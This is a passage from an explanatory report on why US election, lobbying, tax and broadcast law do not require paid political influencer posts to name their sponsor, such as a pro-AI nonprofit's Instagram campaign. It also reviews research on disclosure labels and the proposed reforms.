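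Mozilla recommended that TikTok build a disclosure tool for creators, publish a database of ads that included paid partnerships, and make its political rules cover every form of paid influence. TikTok now has a disclosure tool, and its ban on paid political content expressly covers paid creators. It has done less about the database. Its 2023 branded content policy provides for adding paid posts to a public library "where required by law", so TikTok did not promise US viewers a full record.

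Some commercial promotions also leave out TikTok's label. Indicator's *Crying girls will make you rich*, an investigation of mass-produced marketing videos, found accounts promoting an app called Tea without TikTok's label or any other disclosure. TikTok allows paid videos for many apps, so a ban can't be the only reason people hide payments. Sponsors also want ads that look like spontaneous recommendations. If TikTok replaced its political ban with a required sponsor tag, creators could disclose political payments without risking their posts, but some sponsors would still ask them not to.

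Instagram lets many political sponsors pay creators openly, but Linke and Madson did not name their sponsor. Neither Instagram nor the two women appear to have said publicly whether Instagram acted. It could have asked them to add Build American AI's tag to the existing posts, as it asked the Bloomberg meme accounts to do in 2020.

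## Why do election and lobbying laws not require a sponsor's name on these posts?

Federal election law did not require Megan Linke or Uche Madson to name Build American AI. Neither woman is known to have urged a vote for or against a candidate, and even if one had, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) does not treat a paid post on a creator's own account as public advertising. Lobbying law mostly covers contact with officials rather than appeals to the public, and tax law lets the nonprofit keep its donors' names private. If Build American AI had bought television time for the same message, the station would have had to announce who paid.

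### When an ad must carry "paid for by"

Election law calls the "paid for by" line a disclaimer, and "#ad" alone would not satisfy the requirement. If no candidate authorised the message, the disclaimer must say so and give the payer's full name with a street address, phone number or website. The FEC's plain-language guide, *Advertising and disclaimers*, gives an example for an invented group: "Paid for by the Court Jesters Union PAC".

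The regulation itself, in the eCFR's *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*, part of the government's online copy of federal rules, requires a disclaimer in four main situations:

- A political committee, such as a super PAC, makes a public communication.
- Anyone makes a public communication that expressly advocates a candidate's election or defeat.
- Anyone makes a public communication that asks for political contributions.
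- Anyone makes an "electioneering communication", which is a broadcast ad that refers to a federal candidate shortly before an election.

The first three depend on the term "public communication". The eCFR's *Public communication* defines it to include broadcasting, newspapers, billboards, mass mailings, phone banks and other general political advertising. Internet messages count only if they are "placed or promoted for a fee" on another person's website, device, app or advertising platform.

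Build American AI is a nonprofit and does not appear to be a political committee. A group becomes one if it spends more than $1,000 on federal elections and its major purpose is electing or defeating candidates, but Build American AI mainly campaigns on policy. Neither Linke nor Madson is known to have asked for contributions. Their videos would therefore have needed a disclaimer only if they contained express advocacy and counted as public communications.

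The Supreme Court introduced the express advocacy test in Buckley v. Valeo (1976). Congress had required independent groups to report what they spent to influence elections. The justices worried that this requirement could cover ordinary discussion of public issues, so they limited it to messages with words such as "vote for", "elect" or "defeat". Ads that discuss only policy issues "likely fall outside the bounds of campaign finance law and regulation", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Online Political Advertising* (2019).

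The FEC now treats a message as express advocacy if it contains explicit words of that kind, or if a reasonable person could interpret it only as urging a candidate's election or defeat, according to its *Making independent expenditures*. The speaker's intent is irrelevant. Leading the Future may have hoped that Madson's followers would vote for its candidates, but her claim that investing in American AI will bring jobs would still be issue advocacy. The sample script about China, which names no candidate, would be too.

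A super PAC such as Leading the Future faces stricter disclaimer rules than Build American AI. In *Don't forget your disclaimers!* (2026), a July reminder to campaign treasurers, the FEC noted that a political committee's public communications need a disclaimer even when they don't mention voting. If Leading the Future had paid Instagram to boost Madson's video, it would have had to put its name on the ad. Federal election law would have let Build American AI pay for the same boost without a disclaimer, although Meta's own rules would probably have required one.

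### A rule written for television

In the 1990s, many groups avoided the express advocacy test by running television ads in which they attacked a candidate by name and told viewers to call the candidate's office. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a category called electioneering communications, which need a disclaimer even if they never mention voting.

According to the FEC's *Making electioneering communications*, an electioneering communication must refer to a clearly identified federal candidate and run within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. It must also be distributed by broadcast, cable or satellite, and at least 50,000 people in the relevant district or state must be able to receive it. Congress wrote the category to cover the media where the problem had appeared and has not added the internet since.

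The FEC's definitions of electioneering communications and public communications have become awkward as television moves online. In a December petition, Campaign Legal Center (2025) asked the FEC to explicitly include streaming services in both definitions, describing political advertising on those services as a "multibillion-dollar practice".

Extending the electioneering rule to Instagram would not have affected the known posts, because neither Linke nor Madson is reported to have mentioned a candidate. It would matter more for a paid video that praised a senator's position on AI two weeks before an election.

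### What the FEC decided about paid creators

The FEC originally excluded the whole internet from its definition of public communications. A federal court ruled in 2004 that this was too broad, since some online messages were clearly political advertising. In 2006 the FEC added messages that someone paid to place on another person's website.

The FEC's *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of "Public Communication"* (2022), in force since March 2023, extended this to apps, devices and advertising platforms. It also requires written disclaimers to be visible without tapping anything, and those inside a video to stay on screen for at least four seconds. If a full disclaimer would take up more than a quarter of a small ad, the sponsor can use a shorter version that still names the payer and leads to the full one in one step.

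During that process, some commenters asked the FEC to add the phrase "promoted for a fee" so that the rule would cover people paid to share political content even when no money went to a platform. The FEC later adopted the phrase but defined it more narrowly. Under its *Technological Modernization* (2024), in force since March 2024, someone promotes a message for a fee only by paying a website, app or advertising platform to show it more widely.

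The FEC then explained that a video is not a public communication when a political committee pays a creator to post the committee's video on her own page or to make a new one for her followers. Its reason was that she is speaking to people who have sought out her posts. All six commissioners supported the final rule. Sean Cooksey, a Republican commissioner, called it "a win for free speech on the internet" in a statement to Axios (*FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers*, 2023).

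This exclusion appears in the FEC's published explanation of the rule, but it is easy to miss from the regulation alone, because someone who pays Linke for a video could reasonably be said to have placed it for a fee on another person's page. The New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted is slightly inaccurate in reporting that the FEC "has never taken action" on proposals to regulate social media. The agency has never required influencers to disclose payments, but it considered and rejected the idea.

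The FEC's reasoning fits newsletters better than TikTok or Instagram. Both platforms recommend videos to people who don't follow the creator, so many viewers of a successful post never sought the creator out. The FEC also described creators as deciding for themselves what to share with their audiences, which is hard to reconcile with a client supplying the talking points. Even so, the FEC's examples cover commissioned videos, regardless of how many strangers watch them.

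Some cases are less clear. If a creator used part of her fee to boost her own video, she would be paying the platform, so a post with express advocacy would need a disclaimer. The FEC's examples also involve direct payments to an individual, whereas the agency SM4 acted as an intermediary between Build American AI and the creators. SM4's involvement probably makes no difference, since the video still appears on the creator's own page.

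The exclusion applies to super PACs as well. Even if Leading the Future had paid Linke directly, federal election law would not have required her to name the super PAC. Leading the Future would have had to report the payment to the FEC, but such reports can leave out the creator's name. Josh Greene, a left-wing influencer with nearly 800,000 followers, posted two videos criticising Representative Seth Moulton, who was challenging Senator Ed Markey in a Massachusetts primary. Neither video disclosed a payment, and federal filings showed none to Greene for that race. A super PAC supporting Markey then told reporters that it had paid Greene $3,500 through his agency. Federal campaigns don't have to report what their contractors pay to others, so paying through SM4 could have kept every creator's name out of the reports.

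### "Disclosure is not required"

Majority Forward, the Democratic-aligned nonprofit that sought videos about living costs from Kendall Boyle, appears to have relied on this gap in the law. Its agency, Activate HQ, told Boyle not to use the paid partnership label or mention the client, and said that "disclosure is not required". Boyle, who has about 21,000 TikTok followers, said the warnings put her off.

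The agency was probably right about the FEC rules. Boyle would have been posting to her own account, so the videos would not have needed a disclaimer even if she had endorsed a Senate candidate. But the FEC doesn't forbid disclosure, so its rules don't explain why the agency ruled out the label. Majority Forward replied that it had fully followed those rules, but that doesn't explain why viewers couldn't know about the arrangement.

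Activate HQ also paid 13 creators on behalf of Katie Porter's campaign for governor of California, where the law does require disclosure. The agency could therefore have to tell viewers about a sponsor in one state's election but not in a federal campaign elsewhere.

A group that wanted stricter AI laws could use the same gap, but there is little evidence that any has. A few of the X campaigns that Model Republic investigated promoted articles that leaned toward stricter laws, but it is unclear who paid for them.

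### Can the FEC act at present?

The FEC has been unable to change its rules or punish violations since spring 2025. It has six seats and needs at least four members to hold meetings, issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement. Only two remained in early December 2026, the Democrats Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the agency had never gone so long without a quorum and had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters. Roughly a third were nearing the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

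The Senate was due to vote on the evening of 7 December on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, who would bring the FEC back to four members. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that a Senate committee had advanced them on a party-line vote. Their confirmation would let the agency work again, but a new rule on creators would still be unlikely. Major decisions need four votes, so the two Democrats and two Republicans would all have to agree.

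Even a fully staffed FEC with no backlog would not have required a sponsor's name on Linke's and Madson's posts under its current rules. The vacancies matter more for anyone seeking a rule change or a ruling on an unclear case. Campaign Legal Center has petitioned the agency to require disclaimers on political content from paid influencers, but the Miami Herald reported that the FEC had not acted on the request.

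### Why public appeals are not lobbying

Build American AI wants Congress to override state AI laws, so its campaign resembles lobbying in the everyday sense, but the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines lobbying more narrowly. The Act requires people and organisations to register and report quarterly if they make enough "lobbying contacts", which are communications with members of Congress, their staff or senior executive officials about legislation and other federal decisions. Research and planning also count as lobbying if they support those contacts.

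The Act expressly excludes material distributed to the public through a mass medium, so a creator who asks her Instagram followers to call their senators is not making a lobbying contact. If Build American AI's own staff met senators about the federal law, the group might have to report that work in a public database, but the Act would still not require a sponsor's name on any video.

A 2007 Senate ethics bill would have required firms to register and report if clients paid them to stir up public pressure on officials. Senators voted 55 to 43 to remove that provision after opponents argued that it would burden the right to petition the government. The provision might not have covered these videos anyway, because neither Linke nor Madson is known to have asked followers to contact an official. Some state laws do cover paid appeals to the public. New York, for example, requires reports on certain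 campaigns that urge people to contact officials about state legislation.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 generally requires agents who distribute material to influence the American public on a foreign government's behalf to register and to identify their client in the material. An American group that pays mothers to warn about China does not have to provide such a statement, but the videos would probably have needed one if a Chinese ministry had hired SM4 to have mothers praise Chinese AI.

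### Why the donors can stay private

Tax law does not require a sponsor's name on a post either, but it determines what viewers could learn about the sponsor if they knew its name. Social welfare groups such as Build American AI file a public annual return, Form 990. It shows how much the group raised and spent, who runs it, and the five highest-paid outside contractors that received more than $100,000. SM4 could appear on that list, but the creators it paid would not.

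The public copy of a social welfare group's tax return leaves out donors' names. Until a Treasury rule ended the requirement in 2020, these groups had to report to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) the names of people who gave $5,000 or more, although the agency kept them confidential. The groups must still keep the names in their own records in case the IRS asks.

Congress requires more disclosure from political committees than from social welfare groups, which is why Marc Andreessen's and Greg Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future are public. A social welfare group can take part in elections as long as that is not its primary activity, and campaigning on policy generally counts towards its social welfare purpose. Paying creators to talk about AI policy therefore poses little risk to Build American AI's tax status, but paying them to support candidates could eventually endanger it.

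If Build American AI's tax year follows the calendar year, its 2026 return is also not due until May 2027, and it could get a routine extension to November. Anyone relying on the return would learn about the spring campaign at least a year after the videos appeared.

### What a television station would have had to announce

Broadcasting law comes closest to what critics of the campaign wanted. Section 317 of the Communications Act requires radio and television stations that air paid material to announce that it was paid for and by whom. The requirement dates from the Radio Act of 1927 and applies whether or not the message mentions a candidate.

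The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, does not require a separate sponsorship announcement for a commercial that names the company or product, as long as viewers can tell that this is the sponsor. FTC staff similarly accept "#ad" alone when the brand is obvious. An ad about national investment in AI has no such brand, so a station airing it would have to name Build American AI.

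When an organisation pays for a discussion of a controversial public issue, the station must also let the public see a list of the organisation's chief executives, directors or executive committee. If the message concerns a national legislative issue, such as a federal law overriding state AI rules, the station must also keep a public record of who bought the time, when the ad ran and what it cost. Madson's general claim about jobs might not be specific enough to require that record, but an ad asking viewers to support the federal law would be.

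Even these rules usually require only the organisation's name. In Loveday v. FCC (1983), a federal appeals court considered ads against a California ballot measure to restrict smoking. The stations had named a campaign committee as the sponsor, and the measure's supporters wanted them to identify the tobacco companies that funded the committee. The court upheld the FCC's decision that the stations did not have to investigate who was behind the committee. If Build American AI's videos had aired on television, viewers would thus have seen the organisation's name and a way to find out who leads it, but not the names of its donors.

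Section 317 applies to stations, which use public airwaves under a federal licence. Instagram and TikTok don't need a licence, and Congress has not imposed a similar duty on them or their creators.

### The states that regulate paid influencers

The New York Times counted four states that require influencers to disclose paid political messages but did not name them. Fortune (2026), also writing in August, counted two, California and Texas. The higher figure may include states whose general political advertising laws cover paid posts.

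California's governor signed the state's disclosure law on 1 September 2023, according to Gillmore (2023) in *New California Law Asks Paid Websites, Social Media Users to Disclose Campaign*. If a political committee pays someone to support or oppose a candidate or ballot measure online, that person's posts must name the committee. The committee must tell the person about this requirement. The Miami Herald reports that the penalties fall on campaigns, while Fortune reports that California was considering fines for creators who don't comply.

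Tom Steyer's campaign for governor shows how unevenly creators follow the law. A complaint to the state's Fair Political Practices Commission alleged that his campaign had failed to tell influencers about their obligation to disclose, and a news article reproduced by the California State Senate described several paid posts without any disclosure. But another of Steyer's paid supporters began his video with "This is an ad" and named the campaign in his caption. Linke and Madson did not give viewers both an ad label and a sponsor's name.

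Texas acted after the company Influenceable paid young influencers to defend the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, during his impeachment. The Texas Tribune reported that the Texas Ethics Commission voted 7–0 to require disclosure. The rule dates from June 2024 and applies to payments above $100, according to Net Influencer's *House Bill Would Require Disclaimers on Influencer Content Funded by Political Committees*. Texas law defines political advertising as messages for or against candidates, parties, public officials or ballot measures.

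Neither state's law would have covered the known Build American AI posts, wherever the creators lived, because praising an industry does not support or oppose a candidate, an official or a ballot measure. The New York Times also noted that the four states' rules apply only to state and local contests, so they do not cover a paid endorsement of a candidate for Congress either.

### One line in five formats

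Whether the law requires a sponsor's name on Madson's message, that investing in American AI will bring innovation and jobs, depends largely on the format. The table assumes that Build American AI pays in each case and leaves out the FTC's rules, which probably don't cover such a message.

| Version | Does the law require the sponsor's name? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Television spot | Yes | Section 317 of the Communications Act and the FCC's sponsorship rule |
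| Boosted Instagram ad | No | It is a public communication, but not express advocacy. Meta's rules probably require "Paid for by" |
| Paid creator post | No | It is neither a public communication nor express advocacy. Instagram requires a partner tag |
| Paid creator post that adds "vote for" a candidate for Congress | No | It is express advocacy, but the FEC excludes posts on a creator's own page |
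| Paid creator post urging a vote on a California ballot measure | Yes | California's 2023 influencer law, if Build American AI counts as a committee |

The FEC's regulation requires disclaimers only on public communications, so a paid endorsement of a candidate, made without the candidate's involvement, would not need one. The FEC's guide on independent expenditures seems to contradict this. It states that all of them "require a disclaimer", and such an endorsement would normally count as an independent expenditure. But the regulation carries more weight than a summary written for campaigns. Build American AI would still have to report the spending to the FEC once it passed a low threshold, so its name would appear in a public filing even though viewers of the video never saw it. If it also paid Instagram to boost the endorsement, the ad would need a full disclaimer.

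Under California law, an organisation generally becomes a committee once it spends $1,000 in a year on independent messages about state or local candidates or measures. One such video at the $5,000 rate that SM4 offered for TikTok would exceed that threshold.

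## Does naming the sponsor change how viewers judge a post?

Naming the sponsor can change how viewers judge a post, but usually only if they notice the name and know whose interests the sponsor represents. In experiments on political ads, an unfamiliar group's name made little difference on its own, while information about the group's donors often made an ad less persuasive. Separately, ad labels help people recognise advertising and lower trust on average, though results vary a lot between studies.

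No published experiment appears to have tested a lifestyle video about AI policy with and without its sponsor's name. The closest evidence comes from marketing experiments on ad labels in product posts and political science experiments on sponsor names in campaign ads.

### Do viewers notice an ad label?

*Informing Consumers about "Hidden" Advertising* (Boerman and Van Reijmersdal, 2016) reviewed 21 studies and found that awareness of disclosures was "rather low". Noticing a disclosure prompted people to treat the content as an attempt to persuade them.

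Viewers also struggle to recognise paid posts that have no label. In *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, Ershov, He and Seiler (2025) used software to search more than 100 million Twitter posts about 268 brands for the language of sponsored posts. They estimated that 96% of the sponsored posts had no disclosure, or 82% by a more cautious method. In their online survey, many people could not recognise unlabelled sponsored posts. Those posts promoted brands, often with giveaway phrases such as "use code", so an unlabelled video about AI policy would probably be even harder to spot.

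A disclosure's wording and placement can affect whether people notice it and recognise the post as an ad. *The effects of the standardized instagram disclosure for micro- and meso-influencers* (Boerman, 2020) describes earlier research in which "#paidad" helped Instagram users recognise an ad but "#SP" did not, while results for "#sponsored" conflicted. Readers of news articles were more likely to notice a label in the middle of the text than at the top, and larger labels with stronger contrast were also easier to notice. For video, Boerman and van Reijmersdal recommend keeping a disclosure on screen for at least three seconds.

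Boerman also tested Instagram's own label by showing 192 people an influencer's post with either the label "Paid partnership with [brand]" or no disclosure. The label made people more likely to recognise the post as advertising, whether the influencer had fewer than 10,000 followers or between 10,000 and a million. Uche Madson would be in the group with more followers.

### Does a noticed label lower trust?

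People who recognised the ad were more willing to like or share the post and better at recalling the brand, and their closeness to the influencer did not change. Boerman had expected them to feel less close and be less willing to engage. This is useful evidence that a label need not damage a creator, but only about half of the 192 participants saw the label, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss of closeness. Instagram's label also names the brand, so the results can't separate the effect of learning that a post is paid from the effect of learning who paid.

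The broader research is less favourable to advertisers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined results from 61 papers on formats that included blogs, games and television programmes. On average, disclosures made the content less credible, lowered people's opinions of the brand and the source, and made people more resistant to the message.

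Eisend and colleagues then examined why this happens and found that recognising content as advertising helped people remember the brand but did not change what they thought of it. Their opinions changed when they understood that someone was trying to persuade them. An ad label might therefore do little to make Megan Linke's followers sceptical of her political remark if they thought the sponsor was an app maker.

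Findings vary more than these averages suggest. *Sponsored!*, a review of research on influencer marketing, reports negative, neutral and positive effects of disclosure on persuasion. In some of the research that Ershov and colleagues cite, disclosure reduced trust in influencers or lost them followers, but in other work it increased engagement for some influencers. A creator who is open about a deal may seem more honest, which would offset some of the suspicion that the deal creates.

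A label's effect may also depend on who shares the post. In *This Post Is Sponsored*, an experiment on Facebook posts, the word "Sponsored" made people think more about persuasion when a celebrity had shared the post, but not when the brand had. People presumably already know that a company's own post is advertising, so a label would add more to a video like Linke's, in which a mother seems to be speaking for herself.

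### What people say about disclosure

Surveys suggest stronger reactions than most experiments do. *The 2025 Influencer Trust Index* (Santos, 2025) reports on a survey of more than 3,700 US consumers by the National Advertising Division and a research company. Seventy-one percent said that honesty about brand relationships increased their trust in an influencer, and 64% said that not disclosing them reduced it. Seventy percent said they felt deceived when they discovered an undisclosed partnership. But basic labels such as "#ad" did little to increase trust.

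These survey answers are weaker evidence than measured reactions. Someone who never noticed a label can't report how it affected her, and few people will say in a survey that they don't mind being misled. People may also act differently from how they answer. Only 5% of those surveyed trusted influencer content completely, yet 58% had bought something because of an influencer. The 70% figure describes how people feel after discovering a hidden deal, and most viewers of an undisclosed ad never discover it. Santos calls the data "directional". The questions were about brands, so the answers can't show how people would react to a hidden political sponsor.

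A February 2025 survey of about 900 US social media users asked about political influencers. Bruns (2026) summarizes the results in *Perceptions of Influencer Disclosure Ethics in the United States*, notes on a conference talk by the researcher Martin Riedl. People who valued authenticity were more likely to support disclosure of paid political work, while conservatives and people who watched a lot of influencer content were less likely to. Heavy viewers may have come to see paid posts as normal. The survey measured support for disclosure, not whether a sponsor's name would change anyone's mind.

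### What an unfamiliar group's name does

Political scientists have tested sponsor names more directly. *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* (Dowling, Fowler and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 2,020 people recruited online were told about an invented state senate race. Participants rated the two candidates before and after watching a professionally made ad attacking one of them, Mike Erickson. The researchers varied only the disclaimer at the end of the ad, which in most versions named an invented group, USA Forward.

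| Disclaimer | Effect on the attack, compared with no disclaimer |
|---|---|
| "Paid for by USA Forward" | No significant difference |
| The same, plus a statement that the group does not disclose its donors | Little or no reduction |
| USA Forward and its top donors, with amounts in the millions | Weaker, but not significantly |
| Paid for by Erickson's opponent | Significantly weaker |

Every version of the ad lowered Erickson's rating by more than one point on a five-point scale. Adding the name USA Forward did not change the ad's effect. This is the closest available test of adding "Paid for by Build American AI" to an ad, and it suggests that the name alone might not change much.

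An unfamiliar name can still help a sponsor whose real identity would put people off. In *Online political adverts*, Stafford, Gordon and colleagues (2024) showed British voters real Facebook ads about climate change, sex education and shipbuilding. They changed only the apparent source, which was the Labour Party, the Conservative Party or a group such as "Atmospheric Rescue" or "Keep Britain Afloat". The voters rated how interesting and trustworthy each ad was and whether they would click on it.

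The first experiment analysed answers from 201 Labour and Conservative supporters. On a seven-point scale, they trusted an ad about one point more when it seemed to come from their own party than when it seemed to come from the other. They usually trusted ads that seemed to come from unfamiliar groups more than those from the opposing party, but less than those from their own. A second sample of 404 people showed the same pattern with smaller differences. Knowing more about politics did not prevent the effect.

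The shipbuilding ad's real sponsor, Keep Britain Afloat, had ties to the trade union Unite and through it to Labour. Conservatives trusted the ad more under that name than under Labour's, and about as much as when it appeared to come from their own party. The climate ad was an exception. Conservatives trusted it no more when it came from "Atmospheric Rescue" than when it came from Labour.

In those versions, the source's name appeared in three places on the ad. Stafford and colleagues then tested a single line of small print on 1,108 people. Unfamiliar groups still scored slightly higher than the opposing party on trust and interest, but people no longer clearly preferred their own party's ads to the other party's. Many probably did not read the line closely. A name at the end of a long Instagram caption could easily have as little effect.

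### What donor information adds

People react more consistently to information about who funds a group. *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2013) describes an experiment with an attack ad from an unknown group. Participants who learned about the group's donors were more supportive of the attacked candidate. Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013) reports that a news article explaining that the group kept its donors secret hurt the ad even more.

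That seems to conflict with the later USA Forward experiment, in which a line about undisclosed donors had little effect. The format is a likely explanation. Readers of a news article learn why secrecy might matter, while a few words at the end of an ad are easy to miss. Dowling and colleagues suggest that the line was too subtle. On this evidence, someone who had read the Wired article might judge Madson's video quite differently from someone who had only seen the group's name under it.

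*Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) compared attack ads from candidates with attack ads from unknown groups. The groups' ads were more effective until viewers learned about the donors, and then both kinds were equally effective. Ads from groups with small donors did no better than ads from groups with large donors. Viewers may therefore have been reacting to the reminder that someone had funded the group, as well as to who the donors were.

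Build American AI campaigns on policy, so experiments on ballot measure ads are a better match than experiments on ads attacking candidates. *Reading the Fine Print* (Lesenyie, 2020) tested six ads about California ballot measures with no disclosure, only the campaign's name, or its main donors. Compared with no disclosure, the campaign's name made no difference to support for three of the ads and reduced it for some of the others. Participants who saw the donors mostly based their support on how credible they found those donors.

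One campaign Lesenyie describes was called Californians to Protect Our Right to Vote. The name suggests a citizens' movement, but Pacific Gas & Electric, a power company, created the group. The company supplied $46.4 million of the $46.5 million the Yes campaign raised for its 2010 ballot measure.

Other experiments found that information about funding added little for voters who already had other sources. Newswise's *Disclosure information may not mean much to voters, study finds* describes the one in Primo's *Information at the Margin*, in which 1,066 registered voters in Florida considered a ballot issue on taxes and illegal immigration. Some voted straight away, while others could first consult newspaper articles, a voter guide and ads. Information about who funded the campaigns made little difference beyond that material. This is a fair objection to disclosure in a well-covered election,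 but it applies less to a lifestyle video, whose viewers don't have newspaper articles and a voter guide to consult.

Existing opinions can also weaken the effect. In *Ads and Editorials* (Lesenyie, 2024), 327 students watched ads about ballot measures, some after reading a newspaper editorial that argued the other side. The editorials changed support for every measure. Naming credible groups as funders had a smaller and much less consistent effect. Followers with firm views on data centres or jobs might likewise pay little attention to who sponsored Madson.

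### Does "Build American AI" inform viewers or reassure them?

Naming the sponsor would probably do a little of both, depending on what viewers would know without it. They would learn more from the name than from a plain "#ad". The USA Forward experiment may understate the value of that information, because its participants could already see that they were watching a political ad.

Naming "Build American AI" as the sponsor would probably reassure viewers more than naming its funders. Left-leaning followers who would distrust the investors behind the group's network could react to the name as the British Conservatives did to Keep Britain Afloat. In the policy brief *Reading the Fine Print?*, Lesenyie (2016) warns that names such as "Citizens for Safety" can mislead voters in this way.

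But the experiments don't show that people actively trust unfamiliar groups. Such groups may do well only because people distrust the alternative, as Stafford and colleagues acknowledge. An appealing name also didn't reliably make an ad more persuasive than no name. Build American AI would therefore have gained little by adding its name to the videos, but the evidence gives no strong reason to expect much harm from it.

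### From campaign ads to a lifestyle video

Creators can influence political opinions even if they rarely discuss politics. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 during the 2024 election campaign. They encouraged some participants to follow five progressive creators for about five months and offered some of them $20 for each of nine quizzes they answered correctly. Some of the other participants followed creators who almost never discussed politics, and the rest received no recommendations.

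Among participants who received the quiz payments, those who followed progressive creators ended up with more liberal policy views than those who followed non-political ones. The difference was about 0.1 standard deviations, which is small but larger than traditional campaign outreach usually achieves. Creators who mostly posted about other subjects changed policy views roughly as much as mainly political creators did, though they posted far fewer political videos. Participants also found these less political creators more informative and trustworthy.

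This supports Build American AI's choice of lifestyle creators, but the experiment did not test ad labels or sponsor names, and it measured months of viewing, not a single video. *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?* (Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, 2026) reports a shorter field experiment with young adults. According to Chmel and colleagues, it lasted a month and found no change in attitudes.

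The findings about missed labels and obscure names probably carry over to lifestyle videos, where viewers pay less attention than study participants do. Placement may also matter more there. Lesenyie's policy brief reports that viewers remembered a sponsor equally well whether its name appeared in the first or last five seconds of an ad, but people scrolling through Instagram often leave before the end.

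The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. Most of the political experiments used ads from groups or candidates participants had no personal attachment to, and many of those ads attacked someone. Linke's followers know her, and they heard her praise AI mildly. Their trust in her might make them forgive a sponsor they dislike, or it might make them feel more betrayed. To find out, researchers would need to show a creator's followers the same video with no label, with "#ad", with Build American AI's name, and with the names of its known backers.

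## What would close the gap, and what are the objections?

None of the main reform bills in Congress would have required the April 2026 posts to name Build American AI. The bills cover either messages about candidates or payments by political committees and foreign governments, and Build American AI is an American nonprofit that paid for praise of an industry. Instagram's partner tag would have shown the name if Megan Linke and Uche Madson had used it. Congress could probably require such a group to name itself on paid posts, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on that kind of requirement for messages with no link to an election. A law that also required the group to name its donors would be much harder to defend.

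### The Takano bill

Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced the *Promoting Authenticity with Influencer Disclaimers Act* (2026), or PAID Act, on 2 June. If a political committee pays for someone to post content online, the post would have to state clearly that the committee paid for it, and an ad label alone would not be enough. The requirement would apply to posts on any subject, so a paid remark about AI and jobs would need the committee's name just as an endorsement would.

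If Leading the Future had paid Linke, the PAID Act would therefore have required her video to name the super PAC, even though she mentioned no candidate. But the nonprofit paid her, and it doesn't appear to be a political committee, so the bill would have required nothing.

The bill might still apply through Leading the Future, the super PAC that had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025. It covers any payment a committee makes "for the purpose of financing" such a post, so if Leading the Future gave that money specifically for creators' videos, the FEC could argue that the super PAC had financed them. A general grant would not be enough. Josh Vlasto's reported control of the campaign would not be enough either, because the bill depends on who paid, not on who gave the instructions.

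NOTUS's *Influencers Embrace Push to Add Disclaimers on Paid Political Content* reports that the bill omits both 501(c)(4) nonprofits and super PACs funded by dark money. This is right about the nonprofits but wrong about super PACs, which are political committees wherever their money comes from. Takano told NOTUS that he hoped to address 501(c)(4) groups in an amended version or a separate bill. Either would matter far more for Build American AI's videos than the original bill, but no text seems to have appeared.

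Senator Adam Schiff introduced a Senate version on 27 July. His office's *Schiff Introduces Bill to Improve Transparency of Paid Influencers Promoting Political Campaigns* (2026) presents the bill as completing changes that the FEC had attempted for more than a decade without clear authority. This is generous to the FEC, which considered covering paid creators and chose not to. Neither version appears to have reached a vote, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats take over the Senate that month, as Greenwood notes, so the sponsors could try again. A new bill would still need President Trump's signature.

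### Changing the FEC's rules

The FEC could require disclaimers on paid creators' posts about candidates without waiting for Congress. Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) asks the commission to treat posts "created or promoted for a fee" as public communications, even when the money goes to a creator rather than a platform. A creator paid to say "vote for" a Senate candidate would then have to name the sponsor.

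Linke's and Madson's posts still would not have needed a disclaimer, because neither woman is known to have mentioned a candidate or asked for contributions. Under the petition's broader reading of the law, anyone who pays for "general public political advertising" must add a disclaimer. But in the statute, that phrase ends a list of media, such as newspapers and billboards, and does not create a separate category of message. The FEC would be unlikely to accept that reading for a video that mentions no candidate.

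In *How to Close the Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole*, Weber (2026) proposes that the FEC adopt the FTC's "material connection" test for endorsements. Creators would have to disclose gifts and special access as well as cash, and sponsored attacks would count as endorsements. The test would include ties to any "political group", which might cover Build American AI. But the FEC enforces election law, and it would probably need a new statute to regulate a nonprofit's message about national investment.

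Weber's main example, the Democratic-aligned programme Chorus, resembles this campaign more than most examples do. Chorus offered creators $8,000 a month to promote candidates and issues, and Wired reported that its contracts barred them from revealing the arrangement. A rule limited to candidate endorsements would miss much of Chorus's work too.

The FEC exempted paid bloggers in 2006 because campaigns already reported the payments and because it considered it unfair to ask more of bloggers than of other people campaigns paid. Campaign Legal Center replies that these reports often name only an agency. The Biden and Harris campaign reported paying nearly $4 million to Village Marketing Agency, which does not appear to publish a list of the creators it hires. The FEC's reasoning is weaker still for Build American AI, because a nonprofit does not report its spending on policy messages to the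 FEC.

Shana Broussard, one of the FEC's two remaining commissioners, supported the 2023 rule but complained in a joint statement with Ellen Weintraub that the agency had "missed a golden opportunity" on paid influencers. She would need three more votes to change the rule.

### Wider federal bills and new state laws

In March, Democrats reintroduced the *DISCLOSE Act of 2026*, a much broader bill on election spending. It would cover payments to influencers "to promote or oppose a candidate", according to the Office of Rep. Chris Pappas' *Pappas, Whitehouse Reintroduce Updated DISCLOSE Act to End Corrupting Influence*. The known Build American AI posts did not promote or oppose a candidate.

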